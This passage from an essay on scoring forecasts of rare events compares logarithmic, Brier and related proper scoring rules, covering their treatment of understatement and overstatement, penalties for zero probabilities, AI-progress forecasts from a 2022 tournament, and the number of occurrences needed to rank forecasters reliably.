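Both standard scores nevertheless give a better result to the forecaster whose report led to the wrong decision. The report of one in 50,000 has an average logarithmic penalty of 0.0011 nats, against 0.0080 for the report of 1%. The Brier penalties are 0.00000023 and 0.000090. This happens because a score adds up the losses of all users. The report of 1% causes needless precautions among users with thresholds between 0.05% and 1%, and some of them lose an amount equal to nearly 1% of the damage at stake. The report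 of one in 50,000 misleads users with thresholds between 0.002% and 0.05%, and none of them loses as much as 0.05% of the damage. The logarithmic score gives each group a total weight of about 3, so overstatement receives the larger penalty because the individual losses it causes are larger.

If only the user with the threshold of one in 10,000 matters, another score would serve better. Buja and colleagues recommend concentrating the weight around the threshold of interest, and they offer a family of weights that can do this, the beta family, *c*^(α−1)(1 − *c*)^(β−1). Setting α and β both to 0 gives the logarithmic score, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score up to a constant factor. The weight is centred on a threshold when α/(α + β) equals that threshold.

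With α = 1 and β = 9,999, the centre is one in 10,000. Scaled so that its total weight is 1, this score gives the report of one in 50,000 an average penalty of 0.00031 and the report of 1% an average penalty of 0.0000007. The forecaster who left the user unprotected now does more than 400 times worse than the one who reported 1%. The score is still strictly proper, but it has almost no weight above 0.1%, so a report of 50% would receive practically the same penalty as a report of 1%, and the score would do little to discourage a forecaster from raising the alarm about everything.

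Weather forecasters face the same conflict with fog at airports, where missing an event has serious consequences. According to a verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, deliberate overforecasting may be justified in such cases even if it causes many false alarms, but squared-error scores penalise it harshly. The logarithmic score also penalises it, though less severely. But a forecaster who gives probabilities can let users decide how cautious to be. An airport that should act at 1% will act on an honest forecast of 3%, and inflating the forecast to 30% would only mislead users with higher thresholds. Overforecasting makes more sense when the forecaster has to answer yes or no, or when users can't be relied on to apply the right threshold.

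### Steeper weights near zero

The thresholds that matter for rare events are near zero. At a threshold *t* in that range, most of the usual scores have a weight close to *t*^(−*a*) for some exponent *a*. The exponent is 0 for the Brier and spherical scores and 1 for the logarithmic score. A higher exponent shifts the weight towards rarer events. It also increases the penalty for understatement relative to overstatement, because an understated report misleads users with thresholds below *q*, where the weight is higher.

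If the reported probability is wrong by a factor *m*, the average penalty under the weight *t*^(−*a*) is *q*^(2−*a*) multiplied by a number that depends only on *m*, *a* and the direction of the error. The table gives that number for tenfold errors. Since the scale of a score is arbitrary, the useful comparison is within each row.

| Exponent *a* | Score | Understating tenfold | Overstating tenfold | Effect on both costs if *q* is ten times smaller |
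|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 0.405 | 40.5 | 100 times smaller |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 1.40 | 6.70 | 10 times smaller |
| 1.5 | Boosting loss | 2.96 | 2.96 | 3.2 times smaller |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito | 6.70 | 1.40 | None |
| 3 | No common name | 40.5 | 0.405 | 10 times larger |

When the exponent is 1.5, overstating a probability by a given factor brings the same penalty as understating it by that factor. Moving from one exponent to another equally far on the other side of 1.5 swaps how overstatements and understatements are penalized. The Itakura-Saito loss, from signal processing, penalizes an understatement exactly as the logarithmic score penalizes an overstatement by the same factor.

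A score for real outcomes with the exponent 1.5 already exists. Buja and colleagues derived it from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many simple classifiers into a better one. The penalty is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) if the event happens and √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) if it does not. At a true probability of 0.1%, reports of 0.01% and 1% both raise the average penalty by 0.047 compared with reporting the true probability. This symmetry comes with a far larger penalty for a single miss. If the forecaster gives an event one chance in a million and it happens, the penalty is 1,000, a million times the penalty if it does not happen. Buja and colleagues already thought the logarithmic score relied heavily on extreme probabilities, and suspected that boosting works in spite of its loss function.

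The Itakura-Saito loss is harder to use on real outcomes. It puts so much weight near zero that users' losses in quiet years add up to an infinite total. Subtracting an infinite constant, so to speak, leaves a penalty of ln *p* if nothing happens and 1/*p* + ln *p* if the event occurs. Honest reporting still minimises the expected penalty. But the penalty for a quiet year is now negative and has no lower limit, so it works as a reward of 6.9 for a report of one in a thousand, 13.8 for one in a million, and more for anything lower. If the event happens after a report of one in a million, the penalty is almost a million. Buja and colleagues knew of no one who had proposed a score without a lower limit. The Itakura-Saito loss is practical where someone already knows the true probability and can compare an estimate with it directly.

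### The shifted-power loss

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating how often a language model produces a particular output on random inputs. The true probabilities are between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and researchers have measured them by brute force. Earlier work used the Itakura-Saito loss, which is infinite when the estimate is zero. Such estimates are common because some methods search for an input that triggers the output and never find one. To avoid infinite losses, the earlier researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

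Parulekar and Liu instead add a small constant ε to the threshold in the weight function, making it (*t* + ε)^(−*a*). They call the exponent α, but it is not the α of the beta family. The resulting shifted-power loss is

∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^(−*a*) d*t* from *q* to *p*.

This is the same sum of users' losses as before, but the weight now stops rising as *t* falls well below ε. The loss is therefore finite at *p* = 0, and its only minimum is still at *p* = *q*. By default, ε is the smallest true probability divided by 100 times the largest factor of error one wants to measure accurately. For probabilities down to one in a billion and errors up to tenfold, ε is one in a trillion. Parulekar and Liu also prove how small ε must be to keep the distortion of such errors below a chosen tolerance.

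With *a* = 2 and ε at one in a trillion, the penalty for a tenfold understatement of a one-in-a-billion event is 6.6, compared with 6.7 without the shift. The penalty for an estimate of zero is about 990 for the same event and about 10 million for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. Halving ε would roughly double both penalties for zero. These penalties are therefore finite but depend largely on the choice of ε, and a few estimates of zero can dominate a method's average.

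To combine many events in one average, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by *q*^(*a*−2−γ). With γ = 0, this cancels the effect of rarity, so an estimate that is off by a given factor counts about the same for every event. A positive γ, or "rarity premium", gives an event that is ten times rarer 10^γ times the weight. The multiplier depends on the true probability and not on the estimate, so it creates no reason to misreport, but it can't be calculated for an accident whose true probability nobody knows.

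Parulekar and Liu suggest settings for four purposes. The last column, calculated from their formulas without the shift, gives the ratio of the penalty for a tenfold understatement to the penalty for a tenfold overstatement.

| Purpose | Exponent *a* | Rarity premium γ | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods even-handedly | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Overseeing product safety | 1.7 to 2.2 | 0 | 1.9 to 8.9 |
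| Stress-testing the far tail | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 22 |
| Auditing catastrophic risk | 3 to 6 | 1 to 2 | 100 to 350,000 |

The settings for catastrophic risk penalize understatement far more heavily than overstatement. With an exponent of 6, calling a one-in-a-billion event certain is penalized no more than understating its probability by 20%. Parulekar and Liu say that an audit for catastrophic risk should tolerate many false alarms, but a method that called everything certain would give the auditors no information. They also offer a more careful way to choose the exponent *a*, which is to decide how many times worse an understatement should be than an overstatement of the same size and then solve for *a*. If a tenfold understatement should be penalized five times as much as a tenfold overstatement, *a* is very close to 2. Under the logarithmic score, that ratio would be about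 0.2 instead of 5.

### Rare questions in a mixed test

Most tests of forecasters mix rare events with common ones, so the choice of score also determines how much the rare questions count. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare question perfectly and answers 50% to all the others, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another answers 5% to every rare question but has enough skill on the common questions to lower the Brier score on them from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's average is about 0.1, so a little skill on the common questions earns a better (lower) score than perfect foresight on the rare ones.

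The logarithmic score narrows the gap but leaves the order the same. Suppose the forecaster with some skill on the coin-toss questions picks the likelier answer each time and correctly gives it a probability of 81.6%. That forecaster's average penalty is then 0.338 nats, compared with 0.347 for the forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare questions. The gap is under 3%, down from 27%.

Questions about rarer events count for even less. Perfect foresight about an event with a 0.1% chance improves the logarithmic score by an average of 0.0079 nats, so it takes 88 such questions to match perfect foresight about one coin toss, compared with 250 under the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues conclude that no amount of skill at very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. With equal numbers of questions of each kind, this is true under the Brier score if the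 rare events have a chance below about 1%, and under the logarithmic score if they have a chance below about 0.3%.

On this measure, the logarithmic score is only about three times as favourable to rare questions as the Brier score. But the measure assumes perfect foresight, which is unrealistic. A good forecaster of rare events more often discovers that a risk is 1% rather than 0.1%, and the two scores differ much more in how they reward this. The inspection described earlier, which would either reveal a 1% risk or rule out an accident, reduces the expected logarithmic penalty by 29% but the expected Brier penalty by only 0.9%.

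Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together. If a test mixes questions about rare and common events, it would also help to report results on the rare events separately. Under either score, they contribute so little to the overall average that ordinary differences on the common events can outweigh them.

### Rankings under different scores

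Older studies of forecasters found that the choice among the popular proper scores made little difference to which forecasters ranked highest. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) found that the rankings under these three scores were highly correlated, though some individuals moved many places. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) tried a much wider range of scores from the beta family. Its data came from a website where members of the public gave probabilities for world events, such as a change of leader or a new conflict between countries.

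In an example from Merkle and Steyvers, ten people answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between their ranks under the Brier and logarithmic scores was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. One forecaster came third under the Brier score but last under the logarithmic score, after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. This forecaster's logarithmic penalty averaged 1.08 nats per question, or about 23 nats in total. Giving a probability of 0.1% to a single event that then happened would account for 6.9 of those. The economist Reinhard Selten considered this sensitivity a serious defect. Ten forecasters are too few to show how much rankings usually change, as Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge, but the example shows that two strictly proper scores can rank forecasters very differently.

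They also compared 624 forecasters, each of whom had answered at least eight questions, with the average forecast of the crowd. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%, and the proportion was similar under the logarithmic score. But under a beta score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, the average beat only 333, or 53%. This score puts most of its weight on low probabilities and almost none above 70%. The questions were worded so that a "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The average forecast did well when things stayed as they were and badly when they changed, which is when this score gives its largest penalties. Individuals predicted change more often and so avoided some of those penalties.

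The comparison is relevant to rare events, although the events in it were not especially rare. It shows that a crowd's average forecast can look excellent under a score that treats high and low probabilities alike, but ordinary under one that mainly counts surprises. Merkle and Steyvers do not recommend the score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45 for general use, calling it "practically non-strict" because it gives almost the same penalty to all forecasts above 70%. The beta score centred on one in 10,000 is also practically non-strict.

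They advise starting from the relative costs of false alarms and misses, and setting α/(α + β) to match. If this ratio is between about 0.2 and 0.8, the remaining choice within the beta family usually makes little difference to how forecasters rank, but it matters more at more extreme ratios. Someone who needs to act at a probability of one in 10,000 is far outside that range, and should expect the ranking to depend on exactly which score they use.

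## Is an unlimited penalty for a single miss justified?

A few extreme forecasts dropped one of Merkle and Steyvers's ten forecasters from third place to last. Selten argued in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998) that a score should not be this sensitive. In passages McCutcheon quotes, Selten complained that it is very hard to judge "how small a very small probability should be". Forecasters usually have no good theoretical reason to say one in 100,000 instead of one in 10 billion. Yet if the event happens, the penalty is 11.5 nats for the first figure and 23.0 for the second.

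### Selten's objection

Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same 200 questions. On 199 of them, A scores better by an average of 0.05 nats, for a total lead of about 10 nats. The last question is about a freak accident, which then happens. B had given it a probability of 0.1%. If A had given it one in ten million, A loses 9.2 nats of the lead and still wins. If A had given it one in a hundred million, A loses 11.5 nats and B wins. The ranking therefore depends on which of these two tiny probabilities A chose, though hardly anyone could justify choosing one over the other.

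Selten calls this hypersensitivity. A score is hypersensitive if a forecast can be arbitrarily close to the true probabilities and still have an average penalty that exceeds the penalty for forecasting the true probabilities by any amount. The logarithmic score is hypersensitive, but the Brier score isn't, because its average excess penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probabilities, so a small error adds only a small penalty.

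If a forecaster gives a probability of exactly zero to an event that happens, their average penalty is infinite, however well they did on the other questions. A forecaster with 999 excellent answers and one such miss therefore ties with one who gave zero to 500 events that happened. Selten objected that the score makes this mistake "an unforgivable sin". Even Shuford and colleagues, whose proof singled out the logarithm, thought the score unusable as it stood. McCutcheon reports that they asked, "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?"

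### How large the penalties get

McCutcheon first answers that the logarithm grows slowly. If a forecaster gives an event one chance in a trillion and it happens, the penalty is about 40 bits, or 28 nats. That is only four times the penalty for giving it one chance in a thousand.

The average penalties are smaller still. McCutcheon considers a coin toss with a third possible outcome, "other", which covers events such as landing on edge or flying off into space. Suppose its true probability is one in 100,000. A forecaster who puts it at one in 10 billion has an average penalty only 0.0001 nats per toss higher than one who reports the true probability. Even for a forecaster who puts it at 10⁻⁵⁰, the difference is only 0.001 nats. The average penalty becomes large only when a forecaster reports a probability with something like a billion zeros after the decimal point, and McCutcheon thinks that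 such a forecaster deserves a large penalty.

The same calculation for an accident with a true probability of 0.1% shows how extreme Selten's cases have to be. A forecaster who reports too low a probability would score one nat per year worse on average than the honest report only if the reported number had 437 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

But these averages include all the tosses in which nothing odd happened, and Selten was worried about comparing two theories after something odd has happened. If the coin lands on its edge, the penalty is 115 nats for the forecaster who said 10⁻⁵⁰ and 11.5 nats for the one who said one in 100,000. McCutcheon's example shows that enormous penalties are rare, but not that forecasters deserve them.

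### A miss as evidence

That argument comes from the theory of evidence. The likelihood ratio between two forecasters is the probability one gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. The difference between their logarithmic penalties is the logarithm of this ratio. If one forecaster reports 0.1%, the other reports one in a million, and an accident happens, their penalties differ by 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

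By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the accident should multiply the odds in favour of the higher figure by 1,000. Someone who was 99% sure that the probability was one in a million, and thought there was a 1% chance that it was 0.1%, should now think the higher figure about ten times as likely as the lower one. A year without an accident multiplies the odds by only 1.001 in the other direction. On this view, the large penalty accurately measures the strength of the evidence from one accident, and anyone who shrinks it ignores some of that evidence. McCutcheon goes further, arguing that one forecast should count as more accurate than another exactly when the outcome gives it more support. Selten knew about the connection with likelihood and called it a theoretical advantage, but did not recommend the score.

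For one yes-or-no question, the argument doesn't favour the logarithm, since every strictly proper score ranks two forecasters in the same order. The choice of score matters when penalties are added up over many questions. Suppose accidents really happen in one year out of 4,000. A report of 0.1% is then four times too high, and a report of one in a million is 250 times too low. The Brier score gives one in a million the lower average penalty, because the difference between it and the true rate is smaller. The logarithmic score gives 0.1% the lower average penalty. The Brier score favours 0.1% over one in a million only if accidents happen more often than once in 2,000 years, while the logarithmic score does so if they happen more often than once in about 6,900 years.

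Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved a general version of this. If two forecasts miss the true probability by the same number of percentage points, one too high and one too low, the logarithmic score gives the lower average penalty to the more uncertain forecast (the one with the higher entropy). The Brier score gives both the same penalty, and the spherical score favours the more confident one. For example, if the true probability is 0.1%, reports of zero and 0.2% are equally far from it, but the average logarithmic penalty is infinite for zero and only 0.0003 nats higher for 0.2% than for 0.1%. A tenfold overstatement is still penalised more than a tenfold understatement, as shown earlier, because it is a much larger error in percentage points.

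Selten would have called this unfair. One of his axioms, Neutrality, requires that if one of two theories is right, the average penalty for believing the other should be the same whichever is right. The logarithmic score violates this axiom, unlike the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, believing one in a million when 0.1% is right adds 0.0059 nats a year to the average penalty, while believing 0.1% when one in a million is right adds 0.0010.

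The likelihood view explains the difference. The excess penalty is the average rate at which evidence builds up against the wrong theory, and that rate depends on which theory is wrong. A single accident is strong evidence against an annual probability of one in a million, but a year without an accident is only weak evidence against 0.1%.

McCutcheon also attacks Neutrality with an example that involves no tiny probabilities. One forecaster gives 1/2 to an event whose true chance is 1/4, and another gives 1/4 to an independent event whose true chance is 1/2. Their excess Brier penalties are equal, as Neutrality requires. Suppose each also forecasts the other's event and gives it its true probability. Scored on the four combinations of the two events, the first forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.750 and the second's is 0.766, although neither has made a new mistake. The logarithmic score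 violates Neutrality even before these correct forecasts are added, with excess penalties of 0.131 and 0.144 nats, but adding them doesn't change those penalties.

### What a report of zero claims

Bayes' theorem multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Anyone who reports zero is claiming, in effect, that nothing could change their mind. Suppose two independent witnesses each report an accident, and each report is 1,000 times as likely if the accident happened as if it did not. Someone who began at one in a million should now think the chance is about 50%, while someone who began at zero should still think it is zero.

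If a scientific theory gives zero probability to something that then happens, the theory is false, and an infinite penalty seems a fair way to record that. A language model's answers to 1,000 questions, however, are separate claims, and an absurd answer to question 57 may tell us little about the answer to question 58. The likelihood argument justifies the infinite penalty for the claim that all 1,000 probabilities are correct, but most people who score a forecaster want to know how far to rely on its next answer.

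There is also reason to doubt that models' zeros are literal. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so if a model writes 0% for an accident and then accepts a news report that the accident has happened, its probability was not actually zero.

### Betting everything on the forecast

The usual illustration of the infinite penalty is a gambler's ruin. A gambler who follows the Kelly strategy, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, bets nothing on an outcome with a forecast probability of zero. Roulston points out that the gambler loses everything if that outcome occurs.

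Suppose a casino offers bets each year on whether an accident will happen, with fair odds based on a forecast of 0.1%. A gambler who reports zero puts everything on "no accident" and gains about 0.1% in each quiet year. After 1,000 quiet years, this gambler has 2.7 times the original stake, but the first accident leaves them with nothing and no way to start again. A gambler who reports one in a million gains almost as much in quiet years. The first accident leaves this gambler with a thousandth of their money, and they need about 6,900 quiet years to win back the loss.

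McCutcheon adds that a person who really assigned zero probability to something true would accept any number of bets against it. As their debts grew, they might think it more likely that they were hallucinating than that they were losing.

The illustration depends on the gambler staking everything each time, so that losses multiply. If the gambler staked one dollar per question, a miss could cost at most a dollar, and a score with an upper limit, such as Brier's, would describe the losses better. Multiplying losses are a reasonable model of an accident that could bankrupt a company or kill its customers, but a poor model of a wrong forecast about rain.

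A user can also avoid being ruined by one forecaster's mistake. Suppose the user divides the original money equally between two accounts, runs each on a different forecaster's advice, and never moves money between them. If one forecaster reports zero and the accident happens, that account is emptied but the other is unaffected. The user always has at least half of what following the better forecaster alone would have produced, so the user's total logarithmic score is at most 0.69 nats worse than that forecaster's, however long the record. The forecaster who reported zero still receives an infinite penalty, which measures the harm to someone who trusted that forecaster completely. Nobody should trust a language model's estimate of a disaster that much.

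### Numbers that nobody meant literally

The likelihood argument also assumes that forecasters mean their figures literally. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 between 0.1% and one in a million is strong evidence if the forecasters worked out those figures carefully. It is much weaker evidence if both only meant "very unlikely" and one tends to write smaller numbers for that.

Human forecasters round tiny probabilities too. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period was 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. Their median for human extinction from AI, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, was 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. Both 2030 figures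 are exact powers of ten, which suggests that many people were choosing how many zeros to write, while the 2100 figures look like attempts at a particular number.

The AI experts gave extinction by 2030 a median of 0.02%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' figure. If the superforecasters' 0.0001% stands for any belief that is nearer to it than to the next power of ten, the real ratio could be anything from about 60 to 630. (An extinction would leave few people to do the scoring, but the same rounding affects forecasts of smaller disasters.)

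Rounding a probability to a fixed number of decimal places can change the penalty for a miss without limit, because a format such as Andrews and Sarkar's four decimal places can round a small probability to zero. The model is then penalized for a probability it did not assign. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can change the penalty by at most 1.15 nats. Researchers can avoid the problem of false zeros by asking for "one in how many?" instead of a percentage.

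Finally, the argument depends on the recorded outcome being certain. If a clerical error changed a "no" to a "yes", the error would count as overwhelming evidence against the system that gave the event the lowest probability.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The same tournament contains a real miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) analyses 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. One concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the report.

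The logarithmic penalties are 3.77 nats for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts. The difference of 1.32 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3.7, which is modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would now give the experts a 79% chance. The Brier penalties are 0.955 for the superforecasters and 0.835 for the experts.

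To compare the scores properly, we need to know how easily the superforecasters could close the gap, which looks larger under the logarithmic score. Suppose each group gave the same probability as before to other events that did not happen. The superforecasters would gain a little on each event and close the gap after about 20 events under the logarithmic score and about 17 under the Brier score. At probabilities of a few percent, then, the two scores give a miss nearly the same importance, and Selten's objection is weak. The objection becomes stronger at much smaller probabilities. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, they would have needed about 126 such events under the logarithmic score and 22 under the Brier score.

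The exact figures call for some caution because the institute probably derived the percentages from forecasts of dates. Its chart shows forecasts of the *year* in which AI would win a gold medal. If so, few participants, if any, wrote down 2.3%, and the number depends partly on how one draws a curve through the dates they gave. The penalties also depend on the wording of the question, since performing at gold level is not quite the same as winning a medal. If someone had insisted on an actual medal and recorded a "no", the penalties would have been 0.02 nats for the superforecasters and 0.09 for the experts, so the superforecasters would have scored better.

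Other people forecast slightly different versions of the event. Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It lists Christiano as below 8% and Yudkowsky as above 16% that an AI built before the contest would be capable of gold by 2025. If the July result counts, the likelihood ratio is at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is fairly weak evidence for settling a dispute that had lasted years. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* covered only open-source systems, so a gold-level result from a closed system would not resolve it.

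The tournament had three more questions about AI benchmarks, and AI did better than both groups expected on all of them. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The table gives the probabilities the institute reports for AI's actual results, along with penalties calculated from them.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Superforecasters' penalty (nats) | Experts' penalty (nats) | Likelihood ratio |
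|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 | 3.7 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 2.63 | 1.39 | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 | 2.2 |

The penalties add up to 10.4 nats for the superforecasters and 6.2 for the experts, and the four ratios multiply to about 65. That product would be 65-to-1 evidence for the experts only if the four results were independent, or if the forecasters had revised each forecast after seeing the previous result. But they made all four forecasts in 2022, and one surprise, that language models improved quickly, probably explains most of what happened. A superforecaster who thought fast progress unlikely, but expected it to show up on every benchmark if it came, would have given the four results together a much higher probability than the product of the separate probabilities. For that person,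 the summed penalty counts what is largely one mistake four times.

On all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The superforecasters' poor results on AI are therefore little evidence about their forecasting in general, though they may be better evidence about forecasts of AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year. AI did solve one, so the penalty is 3.0 nats. But Alexander chose that forecast because it failed, and even a forecaster whose 5% figures are exactly right will have one such failure in every twenty forecasts on average.

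## How many events must occur before the score can tell forecasters apart?

A single surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster, so telling forecasters apart takes a longer record. An exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* compares Alice, who knows the true probability of a repeated event, with Babur, who has it wrong. Students have to explain why Alice will have the lower average penalty in the long run. When the event is rare, most tests are too short to rely on this result.

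### Two models with different numbers of zeros

Suppose a test consists of independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. Model A reports that probability, and model B reports 1 in 10,000. B's penalty is 0.0009 nats lower than A's when the event doesn't happen and 2.3 nats higher when it does. One occurrence therefore cancels B's gains from about 2,560 questions where the event doesn't happen.

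On 100 questions, there is a 90% chance that no event happens, in which case B ranks first. On 1,000 questions, the chance is still 37%. The table shows the results for longer tests.

| Questions | Expected occurrences | Chance of no occurrence | Chance that B ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 11,000 | 11 | 0.002% | 1.5% |

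B's chances sometimes rise as the test gets longer. They go from 8% on 2,500 questions to 20% on 3,000, because a single occurrence is no longer enough to put A ahead.

After 100 questions on which the event did not occur, B leads by only 0.09 nats, a likelihood ratio of 1.09, which is hardly any evidence in B's favor. A ranking alone makes B's position look better than it is, so anyone who publishes rankings on rare events should also publish the size of the leads.

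### Counting occurrences instead of questions

By a common standard, a difference is convincing if it is at least two standard errors. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one test to another. A's expected lead is 0.001 × 2.3026 − 0.999 × 0.0009, or 0.0014 nats per question. The difference between the two penalties takes only two values, 2.3035 nats apart, so its standard deviation is 2.3035 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or 0.0728 nats.

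Over *n* questions, the expected lead is 0.0014*n* and its standard error is 0.0728√*n*. The expected lead reaches two standard errors when √*n* is about 104, so *n* is about 11,000, and about 11 occurrences are expected among that many questions. For the Brier score, the same calculation gives about 20,000 questions and 20 expected occurrences.

For any small true probability *q*, if B understates it by a factor *m*, the expected number of occurrences needed is approximately

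4(ln *m*)² / (ln *m* − 1 + 1/*m*)².

A needs about the same number of occurrences whatever the probability *q*. If the true chance were one in a million and B said one in ten million, A would still need about 11 occurrences, which would take about 11 million questions. If the true chance were 10% and B said 1%, A would need about 100 questions, with ten occurrences among them.

The next table shows how the requirement depends on B's error when the true chance is 1 in 1,000.

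| B's error | Questions needed | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Understates by a factor of 2 | 51,000 | 51 |
| Understates by a factor of 10 | 11,000 | 11 |
| Understates by a factor of 100 | 6,500 | 6.5 |
| Understates by a factor of 1,000 | 5,500 | 5.5 |
| Overstates by a factor of 10 | 470 | 0.5 |

Detecting even a thousandfold understatement takes a test long enough to expect five or six occurrences. A single occurrence would give A a lead of almost 7 nats, but the event might not occur during the test. The chance of seeing no occurrences is 37% when one is expected, 5% when three are expected, and 0.4% when 5.5 are expected.

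Overstatement is much easier to detect, because a forecaster who says 1% loses about 0.009 nats to A on nearly every question. On 470 questions, A would beat that forecaster 92% of the time, usually with no event having occurred. A short test of rare events is therefore fairly good at detecting overstatement but very bad at detecting understatement.

Statisticians have found the same dependence on the number of events when fitting models to data. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proved that when events are rare, the error in a standard model's estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of events, however many records without events there are. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extended the result to a wider class of models. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) simulated an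 extreme case, with two events in a million records. When the researchers redrew the data at random 1,000 times to measure the uncertainty, they could not fit the model in 110 of the redraws. A redraw of a million records misses both events about 13% of the time, which probably explains the failures.

Splitting the same events into more questions doesn't help. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) deals with forecasts that divide a region into bins by place, time and magnitude and give each bin a probability. Finer bins test whether a forecaster knows where earthquakes happen, but they don't increase the number of earthquakes. Likewise, if 365 daily questions replace one question about an accident this year, B still gains 0.0009 nats from a quiet year.

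### Error bars on a quiet record

Researchers normally estimate the standard error from the test results, but this estimate can be badly wrong when events are rare. Suppose A and B have answered 1,000 questions, no events have occurred, and B is ahead by exactly 0.0009 nats on every question. Because the differences don't vary, the estimated standard error is zero, and B's lead is infinitely significant under the usual test. Redrawing the questions at random gives the same result, because every new sample also contains no events.

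If one event had happened among the 1,000, A would lead by 1.4 nats in total, but that lead would not be significant because its estimated standard error would be 2.3. The calculation therefore gives its most significant result when no events have happened and the data are least informative, and that result favors the wrong forecaster.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticise the same habit in tests of language models. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. They show that these error bars are usually far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks, and they recommend Bayesian and other alternatives. They consider the usual method appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but that can be too few for rare events, since 3,000 questions with a 0.1% chance each will produce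 only about three occurrences.

One better method is to calculate the standard error from the disputed probabilities. If A is right, the total difference over 1,000 questions has a standard error of 2.3 nats, and B's lead of 0.9 nats is well within it. Another is to ask which event rates could plausibly have produced the record. A rate of 0.3% would produce no events in 1,000 questions about 5% of the time, so the record is reasonable evidence against rates above 0.3%. A's 0.1% and B's 0.01% are both below that, so we can't tell from the record which is right.

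### Accidents with a common cause

All these figures assume the questions are independent, but AI systems often share a base model, a supplier or a security flaw. Suppose the 1,000 questions concern 100 groups of ten systems, and a flaw always affects a whole group. Each system still has a 0.1% chance of an accident, and A's expected lead is unchanged. But there are now only 100 independent chances for an accident, so B ranks first 90% of the time instead of 37%. A would need about 108,000 questions for its expected lead to reach two standard errors.

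Partial dependence between outcomes also increases the required number of questions, by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ if each group contains *k* questions whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ. For events this rare, a correlation of 0.1 means that after one system in a group has an accident, each of the others has a chance of about 10% instead of 0.1%. At this correlation, A needs about 20,000 questions with groups of ten and about 117,000 with groups of a hundred.

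*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to plan how precise a test of language models will be. For rare events, the useful count is the number of separate causes that have produced an accident. Twenty accidents from one faulty update are closer to one independent event than to twenty. Similarly, the four AI surprises in the 2022 forecasting tournament were probably closer to one than to four.

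### The forecaster's dilemma

Only the occurrences seem to carry much information, so a reader may want to compare forecasters on the disasters alone, as newspapers tend to do. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines about economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis and weather services that had missed storms. It also mentions the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the failure to warn the public. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014, and Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals in 2015.

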